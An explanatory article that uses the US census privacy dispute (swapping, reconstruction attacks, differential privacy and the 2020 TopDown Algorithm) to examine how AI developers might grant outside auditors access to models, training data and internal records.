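# What the US census privacy dispute teaches about giving AI auditors access to models and training data

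## What do census statistics and AI audits have in common?

The US Census Bureau, part of the Department of Commerce, counts the population every ten years and publishes the results as statistical tables. For the 2020 census, it added calibrated random errors, known as noise, to most of the counts it published so that nobody could work out a person's answers from the tables. States, researchers and political groups disputed the amount of noise and the Bureau's right to choose it, and in June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned the method.

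Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a related decision when outside researchers ask to examine their models, training data and internal safety records. They have to decide how much to show, in what form and to whom. Like the Bureau, they hold confidential material that other people have good reason to want to learn from, and they usually release something less than the material itself.

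### The Census Bureau's two duties

Census figures determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. States use them to draw electoral districts, and the federal government relies on them to distribute hundreds of billions of dollars. Many of these uses require local detail. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) puts the output of the 2010 census at about 150 billion statistics, many of them for single census blocks, which had 29 residents on average. The section of the U.S. Code on *Statistical agencies* requires each agency to disseminate relevant and timely statistics, and also lists confidentiality among its responsibilities.

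The stricter rules on confidentiality are in Title 13 of the US Code. Section 9, which the Census Bureau's *Title 13* page reproduces, forbids the Bureau to use people's answers for anything except statistics, to show individual reports to anyone but sworn staff, or to publish anything that would let a reader identify a particular person's or business's data. An employee who breaks the rule risks up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to the Bureau's *Federal Law* page. The rule also has a practical purpose, because people who worry about privacy are less willing to respond.

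These duties conflict because every published figure reveals a little about the records behind it. In *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance*, a Census Bureau report, McKenna and Haubach (2019) observe that the laws require the Bureau both to publish and to protect data but do not indicate how to balance the two. Much of the later dispute arose from this lack of guidance.

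Disclosure avoidance means changing or withholding statistics to protect confidential facts. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021) uses the example of Alice, who wants to know how Bob answered the question on race. If she knows only that Bob lived in Montana in 2010, she can look up that 89.4 percent of respondents there reported "White Alone" and guess that Bob did too. She could have made the same guess if Bob had never filled in the form, so the statistic does not disclose his answer. But if Bob is the only resident of his census block, and the table for that block shows one person of "Some Other Race Alone", Alice can read his own answer from the table. Disclosure avoidance tries to prevent the second kind of inference while leaving the first possible.

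### One village, four treatments

In a hypothetical village of 40 people, split between racial groups A and B, the risky figure is the count of one child in group B. A neighbour who knows the family could look for the same child in other tables, such as those on age or family relationships, and learn the child's other census answers.

| Residents | True count | Coarsening | Suppression | Swapping | Added noise |
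|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, group A | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Children, group B | 1 | 0 | withheld | 0 | 3 |
| Adults, group A | 26 | 25 | 26 | 28 | 27 |
| Adults, group B | 4 | 5 | withheld | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 39 |

Coarsening means publishing less detail. Here the statistician has rounded every count to the nearest five, so a reader who sees 0 knows only that the true number is 0, 1 or 2. Merging the racial groups and publishing 10 children and 30 adults would also be coarsening. Agencies have long rounded and grouped figures, though *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?* (Mather, 2026) notes that they have generally combined this with other methods.

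Suppression means leaving values out. Withholding only the 1 is not enough, because anyone can recover it by subtracting the other three cells from the total. The statistician therefore withholds a second cell too, which is called complementary suppression. The remaining values are exact, but many may be missing. The Census Bureau's *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021) estimated that if the bureau had applied its last full set of suppression rules, from 1980, to the 2010 census, more than 80 percent of small areas would have had no data in two key tables used for drawing electoral districts.

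Swapping happens before anyone makes a table. In the example, a group B family of two adults and one child has traded places, on paper, with a group A family of the same size in the next village. The numbers of adults and children stay correct, but the racial counts change. The Bureau used swapping from 1990 to 2010, and in 2000 and 2010 it matched households on total size and number of adults, as in the example. It kept the swapping rate secret, so users could not tell how much swapping had altered their figures.

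The last column shows the most direct form of noise infusion, in which the statistician adds a random number to each count. The cells received separate draws, so they sum to 41 while the published total is 39. An agency would normally correct such mismatches afterwards. Noise infusion is also the name of a wider category, and what it includes became important with the 2026 ban. The Department of Commerce order that contains the ban, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), defines noise infusion as adding random values to certain entries of a dataset. This left it unclear whether swapping counts, since swapping adds nothing to any entry. In August, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) clarified that noise infusion includes both swapping and synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate the real ones.

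### What AI auditors ask to see

An AI auditor is an outside person or body that examines a developer's models, data or safety claims. Some are public, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and others are private, such as METR and Apollo Research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors of the most capable systems need far more than the public can see, including model internals, training details, governance records and staff interviews.

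Auditors' requests fall roughly into four groups. Auditors want a model's outputs, to find out what it can and will do, and its internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They also want the training data. Researchers studying openly available training datasets have found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Finally, auditors want internal records, such as the results of the developer's own safety tests, to see where to look next.

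The usual vocabulary for access to the model itself comes from software testing, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adapted it as follows:

- **Black-box access** lets an auditor send inputs to a model and study the outputs. Sometimes the auditor also sees the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.
- **Grey-box access** adds limited information about the inside, such as some of the internal states or the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next word.
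- **White-box access** opens the whole model. The auditor can inspect its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has set and that fix its behaviour, and can fine-tune it, which means training it further.

None of these kinds of access includes training data, source code or internal records. Casper and colleagues call access to those "outside-the-box". An auditor could have complete white-box access to a model without having seen any of the documents it was trained on.

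Deeper access lets an auditor draw stronger conclusions. Casper and colleagues describe a model that might flatter its users' political opinions. With black-box access, an auditor can try many conversations and report finding no flattery. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal states differ between a user who claims to be conservative and one who claims to be liberal. If they don't, the evidence against this kind of flattery is much stronger. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, which is consistent with the view that a rigorous audit needs more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, and days rather than weeks to work.

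### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) described an option between publishing an AI system and keeping it secret. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, and users work with it through an interface that the developer controls. Shevlane argued that this is possible because a file of weights is both a tool and information that people can inspect, copy and pass on. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

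Structured access needs controls on use, which govern who may use the system and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from getting around those limits by retraining the model or building a copy. Shevlane's main early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI let approved customers use over the internet without giving them a copy. The company could cut off customers who broke its rules.

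Shevlane wrote mostly about ordinary users, but also suggested that researchers could upload an analysis tool. The developer would run it on the model and return only the results. Similarly, a statistical agency keeps the records, does the calculation and releases an answer. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, applied the idea to outside research, aiming to give each researcher "minimal sufficient access". They concluded from interviews and a review of earlier studies that the access researchers need varies greatly between research areas, so a single interface is unlikely to suit every audit.

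Shevlane acknowledged the criticism that the scheme concentrates power in developers, who may have commercial reasons for restricting access. To address this, Shevlane proposed letting governments or independent bodies set the rules, including a minimum level of access for outside researchers.

### What a developer has to protect

A developer that opens its systems to an auditor may expose people's data, trade secrets, model weights, dangerous capabilities and secret test questions. Privacy methods from the census suit some of these risks far better than others.

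The closest match to census data is the personal data in AI training collections. These collections contain writing by and about enormous numbers of people, and an auditor often needs only a fact about the whole collection, such as how much of it is medical advice, not any one person's page. But a census holds one record per person, with the same few fields in each, while one person may appear in thousands of training documents, including some written by others.

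The Census Bureau's methods may not protect an AI developer's trade secrets. Title 13 covers businesses, and the Bureau still uses suppression in its economic census, but a business in those tables is hidden among other businesses. An AI developer's secrets are largely facts about the whole, such as the mix of sources in its training data or the size of its model. Disclosure avoidance is meant to let facts about the whole through, as it does with Alice's guess about Montana, so noise that concealed every document could still leave the mix of sources visible. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators may also be able to work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it returns with its answers.

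Weights and dangerous capabilities have no real counterpart in a census. Someone who copies the weights has the entire system and can try to remove its safeguards. A dangerous capability causes harm when someone uses it. Auditors may need to test a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and a dishonest auditor could use that version for a cyberattack. Shevlane argued that selective disclosure works well for facts such as medical data but badly for practical know-how, because no amount of know-how enables only beneficial uses.

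A score over several hundred test questions hides each question somewhat as a census count hides each resident, so a developer can publish scores and keep the questions private. If the questions leak, they may end up in training data, and later models will score well on them without having the ability they are meant to test. In AI audits, though, the auditor also has tests to keep secret. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows an auditor's tests can adjust the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

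### Limits of the comparison

Census tables have millions of readers, most of them unknown to the Bureau, and it cannot recall a table once it is published, so all the protection has to be in the figures themselves. An audit has only a few readers, and because the developer knows who they are, it can screen them, bind them with non-disclosure agreements, log what they do, have them read documents in a supervised room, or even take them in as embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's. The Bureau also uses controls of this kind when it knows who the readers are. McKenna and Haubach report that in 2019 it had 25 secure research centres where approved outsiders, sworn to secrecy for life, worked with confidential records and could take results out only with an official's approval. For many audits, these centres may be a better model than the published tables.

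The two holders also differ in whom they are protecting. The Bureau keeps answers confidential to protect respondents. It also benefits, since people who fear exposure stop answering, but its interest in confidentiality is aligned with theirs. A developer's interests are more mixed. Charnock and colleagues list as a risk of wider access that "concerning model behaviours", which an auditor would treat as findings, might become public and damage the company's reputation. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on their private information.

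An appeal to privacy or security may therefore be well founded, convenient, or both, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which. Casper and colleagues give an example from 2021. While lobbying over the European Union's draft AI law, Google claimed, without offering evidence, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code.

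## Why can a data holder not answer every question exactly?

Suppose two people live on a census block, and a statistical agency reports that their average age is 35. Either of them can double the average and subtract their own age to learn the other's. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2018) use this example in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* to introduce the reconstruction attack. In this attack, someone works out individual records by treating many published statistics as equations and finding a set of records that satisfies all of them.

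### A block of seven people

Their main example is an invented block with seven residents. The agency knows everyone's age, sex, race and marital status but publishes only the figures below. It withholds any statistic that is based on fewer than three people, such as those for black males, white females and single adults.

| Group | People | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
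| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black and female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

The three males have a mean age of 44, so their ages add up to 132. Their median age is 30, so the other two ages add up to 102, and the younger can be at most 30. That leaves 30 possible combinations, from 1, 30 and 101 to 30, 30 and 72. Without the median and the mean, there would be 317,750.

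The other rows settle the rest, and pencil and paper are enough:

1. The four black residents' ages add up to 194. Three of these residents are female, and their ages add up to 110. The fourth is therefore a male aged 84, although the agency withheld the figures for black males.
2. The males' ages add up to 132, and two of them are 30 and 84, so the third is 18. The males aged 18 and 30 must both be white.
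3. The three white residents' ages add up to 72. Taking away 18 and 30 leaves a white female aged 24.
4. The median for the four black residents is 51, so their two middle ages add up to 102. One of these is 36, the median for black females, so the other is 66. The remaining black female is 8.
5. The four married adults' ages add up to 216. Only 30, 36, 66 and 84 do so, which means that the other three residents are single.

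An attacker would use software for this work. Garfinkel and colleagues turned the table into a logical formula with 6,755 true-or-false variables, and a free program solved it in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop. The program also confirmed that no other set of seven people fits the table.

Publishing less helps only up to a point. If the agency also withholds the last row, two solutions remain instead of one. If it publishes that row but withholds the rows for males and females, there are eight solutions, but all eight contain the same four black residents with the same ages and marital status. An attacker who can't rebuild the whole block can still be certain about those four. A reader who knows the agency's rule can also infer from a blank cell that the group is probably very small.

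### The two towns with breweries

The same thing can happen when an agency merges small categories, a method called coarsening. This matters because the Department of Commerce's June 2026 order left coarsening as the main permitted method. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a blog post that other leading privacy researchers co-signed, gives the example of a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, that each have one brewery and one bottling company. An exact count of brewery workers in North Bend would disclose one firm's data, so the agency publishes broader totals: beer-related jobs in each town, brewing jobs in the county and bottling jobs in the county.

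With invented numbers, let there be 17 beer-related jobs in North Bend and 28 in South Bend, of which 32 are in brewing and 13 in bottling. If every firm has at least one employee, the North Bend brewery could have anywhere from 5 to 16. But two of the firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company, are publicly owned. Suppose that the agency also publishes the total for publicly owned beer businesses, which is 20. Adding this to the brewing total counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. The reader subtracts the South Bend total and halves the result:

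(32 + 20 − 28) ÷ 2 = 12

The North Bend brewery has 12 employees, and the other three figures follow by subtraction. Every published total covered two firms, so none gave any firm's size directly.

The example assumes that the reader owns none of the firms, because an owner could subtract their own figure from a two-firm total to get the other firm's. An agency might therefore require at least three firms in every total, but this wouldn't be enough either. If it published the total for each group of three of the four firms, a reader could add the four totals and divide by three to get the county total, then subtract each group's total from it to get the figure for the firm left out.

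### How inexact the answers have to be

If exact answers are dangerous in large numbers, a holder may hope that slightly inexact ones are safe. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how large the errors need to be. They modelled a database as a string of n bits, d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, with one bit for each person. A 1 might mean that the person has a certain illness. A question picks out a set of people, q, and asks how many of them have a 1. The exact answer is

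a(q) = Σ dᵢ, summed over every person i in q

and the holder replies with a number that may be wrong by up to E. Dinur and Nissim proved that if E is much smaller than √n, an attacker can rebuild almost the whole string, using an amount of computation that grows only as a polynomial in n. To prevent this, the errors must be at least of the order of √n, which mathematicians write as Ω(√n).

The simplest case is an attacker who has unlimited time and asks, for every possible set of people, how many are marked 1. If every reply is within E of the truth, the attacker can find a string that agrees with all the replies to within E, because the true string does. Let k be the number of people whom the attacker's string wrongly marks as 1. One of the questions was about exactly these people. The true answer was 0, so the reply was at most E. The attacker's string gives the answer k, which must be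 within E of the reply, so k is at most 2E. By the same reasoning, the string wrongly marks at most 2E people as 0, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E people. If the database covers 10,000 people and every reply is accurate to within 50, the attacker gets at least 9,800 right.

An attacker cannot ask every possible question of a large database, because there are 2ⁿ of them. The 2003 result matters because it showed that a feasible attack also exists. Garfinkel and colleagues write that a surprisingly small number of random questions can be enough.

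The result still allows useful statistics. In a database of a million people, √n is 1,000, and an error of that order hardly matters in a count of half a million. For a census block of 29 people, treated as a database of its own, √n is about 5, a serious error in a count that small. These figures are only a rough guide, because the theorem gives the rate at which the errors must grow with the database, not their exact size. It also applies to a holder that answers a great many questions. A holder that answers only a few can be much more accurate.

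### The Bureau's attack on its own tables

The Census Bureau answers a great many questions, and its rules for 2010 were inconsistent. After swapping, it treated the resulting file of 309 million individual records as confidential and released only a 10 percent sample of them, with locations no more precise than areas of at least 100,000 people. Yet it published tables from the same file for single blocks with no further protection, because statisticians generally assumed that totals reveal less than records.

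Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. Most of them worked for the Bureau, which paid for the research. They took 34 of the published tables, which contained about 5 billion independent statistics, or roughly 16 per resident, and tried to rebuild every person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (in the census, whether someone is Hispanic).

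Two of the tables gave the exact number of males and females on every block in each of 38 age groups, which were single years up to 21 and mostly spans of two to five years after that. Apart from the exact ages of people over 21, the only thing left to work out was each person's race and ethnicity. On one block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 12 black and 4 white residents, only one set of individual records fit the tables. Those records included one man aged 67 to 69 and listed him as white, so anyone who knew a man in his late sixties there could look up his race.

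To find out how often this happens, Abowd and colleagues calculated for each block how far any two sets of records could differ while still producing the same tables. On 70 percent of inhabited blocks, they could not differ at all. These blocks are smaller than average and hold 97 million people, about a third of the population. An outsider could repeat the calculation with public data alone, and so would know which blocks they had rebuilt perfectly. Across the country, no alternative set of records could differ in more than 20.1 percent of records.

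"Perfect" here means identical to the swapped file, with ages grouped. An attacker would still have to attach names to the records, and swapping might have changed those records.

### Would guessing have worked as well?

The Bureau had presented earlier versions of these results since 2019, and they became its main justification for adding noise to the 2020 census. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that the Bureau had never compared its attack with random guessing. They published this working paper in a journal the following year. Both work at the University of Minnesota, whose population centre supplies census data to researchers.

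At that time the Bureau was reporting that 46.48 percent of its reconstructed records matched a real person on the same block by exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and filled them with people of random age and sex, in the national proportions. When they drew further random combinations of age and sex, 52.6 percent matched someone on the simulated block. If they also gave everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block, which is right for 77.8 percent of people, the expected match rate on all four traits was 40.9 percent, less than six percentage points below the rate from the Bureau's elaborate attack.

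They also pointed out that the Bureau's match rate was about three times higher on large blocks than on small ones. Chance matches would follow this pattern, because a large block is more likely to contain somebody of any given age and sex. A genuine reconstruction should do best on small blocks, where there are fewer people to tell apart.

This is a good objection to the 46 percent figure, but it proves less about the attack than it seems to, because most of the Bureau's misses came from having to guess an exact age within a range. Abowd and colleagues later found that 46.6 percent of reconstructed records agreed with the original, unswapped census on exact age and the other traits, while 91.9 percent agreed if age only had to fall in the right group. Ruggles and Van Riper knew about this problem and wrote that one set of published tables "can easily be rearranged into individual-level format"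 with almost perfect accuracy, apart from exact ages. The two sides therefore largely agree that the records can be rebuilt, but disagree about whether rebuilding them tells an attacker anything new about a particular person.

On blocks with fewer than ten people, random guessing also did badly in the Minnesota simulation, getting age and sex right in just 2.6 percent of cases. The Bureau got all four traits right in slightly over 20 percent. The simulation's matching rule was also looser, because any number of random draws could match the same resident, while the Bureau let each census record match only once.

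### People who differ from their neighbours

Abowd and colleagues answered the main objection by adding the missing comparison. They imagined an attacker who has a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, and uses the reconstructed records to fill in each person's race and ethnicity. They tested this with two lists. One came from commercial data that the Bureau had bought around 2010, which was often wrong or out of date. The other came from the census itself, with race and ethnicity removed, to represent an attacker with very good information. They then replaced the reconstructed records with two methods of guessing. One always chose the most common race and ethnicity on the block, and the other chose at random in proportion to each group's share of the block's population.

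The table gives the percentage of attempted inferences that were correct, first for everyone and then for the most exposed group. Each person in this group lived on a block whose records were perfectly reconstructed, was the only person there of their sex and age group, and did not share the block's most common race and ethnicity.

| Source of race and ethnicity | Everyone, commercial list | Everyone, accurate list | Most exposed, commercial list | Most exposed, accurate list |
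|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2 | 77.9 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Most common on the block | 45.9 | 76.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Random, in proportion | 39.9 | 66.3 | 20.9 | 20.2 |

The critics were right about the population as a whole, since guessing the most common answer worked about as well as the reconstruction, and slightly better with the commercial list. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) makes a similar comparison and calls the guesser's method a "simple inference non-attack", because the Bureau intends people to be able to learn the majority race of a block. Alice's guess about Bob in Montana was this kind of inference.

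The average doesn't show which people the guess gets wrong. An attacker who assumes that everyone on a block is the same race will be wrong about someone whose race differs from that of most neighbours, but an attacker who has reconstructed the block's records can get that person's race right. For the most exposed group, the reconstruction was right about 19 times in 20, while the simple guess was almost never right. Without that person's own census form, the tables would have contained no matching record, so the attacker could only have learned the person's race from the form, which makes it a disclosure.

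Abowd and colleagues speak of 3.4 million vulnerable people and 95 percent accuracy, but the attacker did not find records for everyone in that group. With the accurate list, the attacker found a record for 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million. With the commercial list, the attacker was right about 560,000. Swapping hid more than a quarter of the group from an attacker with the accurate list, but it did little to make inferences about the rest unreliable. Outside this group, the attack was less accurate but still much better than guessing. Nearly 24 million people lived on blocks with fewer than 100 residents and differed from their block's most common race and ethnicity, and more than half of the attacker's inferences about them were correct.

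Ruggles and Van Riper also argued that an intruder could not tell which inferences were true. Replying to a critic, Ruggles added that a private investigator would give up after discovering that most of the reconstructed data were wrong. The Bureau's later results weaken this argument considerably, because an attacker can use public data to identify which blocks were reconstructed perfectly. But the attacker can't see which records in those blocks the Bureau had swapped. Abowd and colleagues could check against the original answers, but an outsider would need a survey or another source of true answers to estimate how often swapping had misled them.

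Ruggles and Van Riper consider it implausible that anyone would mount a malicious attack. They note that the census contains only a few basic facts, which are often available from voter registration or property records. Abowd and colleagues reply that they used race and ethnicity only as an illustration, and that a larger attack might show that a couple is in a same-sex marriage, that a child is adopted or that a household has more people than its lease allows. They did not attempt this larger attack, so the risk to those answers has not been measured. In any case, Title 13 makes no exception for facts that are not sensitive.

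Abowd and colleagues also repeated the attack on 2010 records after running them through the 2020 census's noise system. Accuracy for the most exposed group fell to about 22 percent, close to the accuracy of guessing at random in proportion to the block's makeup. When they instead swapped half of all households, accuracy stayed above 76 percent.

### Why approving each question is not enough

None of the 34 tables was especially revealing by itself. An earlier version of the attack used only 32 of them and rebuilt 65 percent of blocks perfectly. Including two more tables about race raised this to 70 percent and added 14.3 million people. An official reviewing those two tables on their own would have seen nothing unusual, just as the total for publicly owned beer businesses was harmless until someone combined it with the other four.

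A holder could try to check each new question against all the answers it has already given. Computer scientists studied this approach in the 1970s, as databases that answered users' questions directly were becoming common. Garfinkel and colleagues report that the check grew exponentially harder over time, and that researchers eventually proved it NP-hard, meaning no generally fast method is known. Adding noise to the answers turned out to be easier. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that grew out of this work, also lets the holder add up the leakage from all its answers.

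An AI developer that lets auditors ask about its training data faces the same difficulty. Suppose an auditor asks how many documents mention a certain clinic, and later how many mention it but don't come from one patient's blog. Both counts may be in the thousands and pass any rule against releasing small numbers, but subtracting one from the other reveals how many of the patient's posts mention the clinic. If two auditors ask one question each and share the answers, a developer that reviews each auditor's requests separately won't notice. Repeated questions can also reveal parts of the model itself. The developer needs to check each new answer against a single record of everything it has released to any auditor or to the public.

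## How did the 2020 census system add noise?

Differential privacy lets a data holder track how much private information its answers leak in total, because the holder adds noise of a known kind. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 2006, and the Census Bureau first used it in 2008, for a web map of where people live and work. The Bureau replaced swapping with differential privacy for the 2020 census.

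*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that produced the redistricting data. These are the tables of population by race, ethnicity and voting age that states use to draw electoral districts.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Let x be a set of census records, and let x′ be the same set with one person's record changed. A randomised procedure, M, turns the records into published results. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

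P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ

P is probability and e is a constant, about 2.718. Epsilon (ε), the privacy-loss budget, limits how much one person's answers can raise the probability of any result. If ε and δ are both zero, the results cannot depend on anyone's answers, so they are useless. As ε grows, the results can come closer to the true figures.

Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. It should be smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen person's whole record would satisfy the inequality with δ = 1/n and ε = 0. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy.

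The guarantee limits how much one person's answers can change what an attacker learns. Alice can therefore still guess Bob's race from the figures for Montana. But suppose she knows every census record except Bob's and thinks he is equally likely to have given either of two answers. With pure differential privacy and an epsilon of 0.5, no published result can make her more than 62 percent sure of either answer. With an epsilon of 2, the limit is 88 percent.

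In the tables about people, the guarantee protects one person's record, the privacy unit. A family of four gets weaker protection as a group, with 4ε in place of ε, because changing all four records can have up to four times the effect of changing one.

### Noise on a single count

Suppose that a block has 10 residents under 18. Changing one person's record can change this count by at most 1, so the count has a "sensitivity" of 1. The Laplace mechanism, one of the simplest ways to achieve differential privacy, adds a random number z with the probability density

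f(z) = (ε/2) · e^(−ε|z|)

Draws near zero are the most likely, and the density falls by a factor of e^ε with each step of 1 away from zero. A published figure of 9 means the noise was −1 if the true count is 10, or −2 if it is 11. A draw of −1 is e^ε times as likely as a draw of −2, which is the largest ratio the inequality allows. No other published figure would give stronger evidence about whether the true count is 10 or 11.

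| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the error | 2 | 0.5 |
| Size that 95 percent of errors stay within | 6 | 1.5 |
| Largest possible change in an attacker's odds (e^ε) | 1.65 times | 7.39 times |

If one person could change a statistic by 5, the noise would have to be five times as large.

The holder can publish epsilon and the formula, so users know how large the errors are likely to be. Only the random draws have to stay secret. The Bureau published its code and settings for 2020, but it could not have published the details of its swapping method without weakening the protection.

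### Every answer spends part of the budget

If a holder answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, at an epsilon of 0.5 each time, the errors would largely cancel, and the average reply would typically be within about 0.2 of the true count. Under a rule called composition, the epsilons of separate answers add up, in this case to 50, which is so high that the guarantee is meaningless.

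A holder with a total budget of 2 could give one answer at 2 or four answers at 0.5, and would then have to stop. The rule covers different questions about the same people, even if the user chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. It therefore covers attacks that combine several harmless-looking totals.

Some counts can share the same part of the budget. Each person lives on only one block, so a holder can publish a noisy population for every block using about as much of the budget as it would for one. The Bureau accounted for the fact that changing someone's address affects two blocks.

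Post-processing, which means adjusting the noisy results afterwards, does not weaken the privacy guarantee if it uses only those results and public information. The same is true of any calculations that other people do on the released results.

### The Bureau's choice of noise

The Bureau began with the Laplace mechanism and then used a whole-number version of it. In 2020 it switched to discrete Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve but takes only whole-number values. The probability of drawing z is proportional to e^(−z²/2σ²), where σ is approximately the standard deviation. Very large errors are much rarer than with Laplace noise, and the Bureau found in tests that the results were more accurate for comparable privacy budgets.

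Bell-curve noise cannot satisfy pure differential privacy. Far from zero, a result can be enormously more likely with one set of records than with another, although such results almost never occur. The Bureau therefore used a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which limits an average of the leakage over all possible results. For every number α greater than 1, it requires that

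D_α(M(x) ‖ M(x′)) ≤ ρα

The Rényi divergence D_α measures how different the two distributions of results are, and a larger α gives more weight to the most revealing results. Rho (ρ) replaces epsilon as the budget and, like epsilon, adds up across answers.

For a set of counts that places each person in exactly one cell, the noise has a variance (σ²) of about 1/ρ, so halving the typical error takes four times the budget. Dividing the budget equally among 100 such sets makes the typical error in each set 10 times larger, compared with 100 times larger under Laplace noise and simple addition of epsilons.

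The Bureau also converted rho into epsilon for the public, with delta set at one in ten billion. Abowd and colleagues caution that a single pair of epsilon and delta values gives a very incomplete picture, because each rho corresponds to a curve of such pairs.

### From the nation down to the block

The TopDown Algorithm takes the confidential census records, after the Bureau has filled in missing answers and corrected errors, and produces a file of artificial records, one for each person and one for each home. The Bureau makes its tables from this file.

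The software first sorts people into 2,016 categories, which combine 63 sets of races, two ethnicities, two age groups and eight types of residence, such as a household, prison or nursing home. It counts the people in each category for the nation, then for each state, county, tract (usually a few thousand people), block group and block. About 5.9 million blocks could have residents, so the block tables contain nearly 12 billion counts. That is about 36 for every person in the country, so most of them must be zero.

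If the Bureau had added noise only to block counts and summed them to get the counts for larger areas, the errors would have accumulated. Abowd and colleagues give an example in which rho is one half and the only statistic is total population. If the whole budget goes to blocks, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each block but about 2,400 in the national total. If the six levels share the budget equally, the standard deviation is about 2.4 at every level. Block counts become less accurate, but counts for almost all larger areas become more accurate.

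The privacy budget for the tables about people was a rho of 2.56. The Bureau divided it unequally, first among the geographic levels and then, within each level, among total population and breakdowns by race, ethnicity, age and residence.

| Level | Share of the budget (%) | Part of that share spent on total population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5 | 0 |
| State | 35.1 | 92.1 |
| County | 10.9 | 76.3 |
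| Tract | 16.8 | 38.2 |
| Block group | 30.6 | 41.6 |
| Block | 4.0 | 0.1 |

State populations received no noise. The 92.1 percent went towards dividing each state's population between American Indian and Alaska Native areas and the rest of the state, because the algorithm processed those areas separately to make their figures more accurate. The Bureau also regrouped blocks to follow the boundaries of towns and cities more closely.

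The Bureau had to divide the privacy budget among statistics with different uses. Redistricting needs detail on race in small areas, while the Bureau's annual population estimates depend more on ages in counties. The Bureau tested possible divisions on 2010 records, because choosing settings to suit the 2020 records would have leaked information about them.

Each statistic's share of the privacy budget determines how much noise it gets. A county's total population received 76.3 percent of 10.9 percent of the total rho of 2.56, or 0.213. The variance of the noise is 1/0.213, or 4.7, which gives a standard deviation of 2.2. The average error should therefore be about 1.7 people, and it was 1.75 when the Bureau ran the final settings on 2010 data.

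Finally, the software turns the noisy counts into a consistent table. Beginning with the nation, it looks for the table that minimises

Σ (cᵢ − mᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where mᵢ is a noisy count, cᵢ is the corresponding count in the adjusted table and σᵢ² is the variance of the noise, so that more accurate counts have more influence. No cell may be negative, and the table must agree with any figures that the Bureau has decided to keep exact. The software then rounds the cells to whole numbers in a way that preserves those figures. It treats the national table as final and repeats the process for the states, which must add up to the nation, and so on down to blocks.

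In early versions, the tiny changes that rounding made to many cells could add up to a large change in a total. Over part of the range of privacy-loss budgets, a bigger budget also made the results worse. The Bureau corrected this by making the rounding step keep totals, as well as individual cells, close to their values before rounding.

### Figures kept exact

The Bureau added no noise to the following figures, which it calls invariants:

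- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico
- the number of housing units on each block
- the number of occupied group quarters of each type on each block, such as prisons, nursing homes and student housing

The number of people living in these buildings did receive noise.

Keeping these figures exact was a policy choice. The Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" for dividing seats in the House of Representatives among the states. According to Abowd and colleagues, only the number of seats for each state strictly had to be unaffected by noise. The Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee decided that exact state populations were the clearest and most practical way to achieve this. The committee kept the counts of buildings exact because the Bureau already shares such counts with local governments, which help update its address list.

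The U.S. Census Bureau's *Invariants Set for 2020 Census Data Products* (2020) explains that the committee decided not to keep state-level populations exact for tribal areas, because some states have very few residents in such areas. The committee instead gave these areas a separate, larger privacy-loss budget. The 2020 list of invariants also omitted the number of adults and children on each block, which swapping had left unchanged in 2010.

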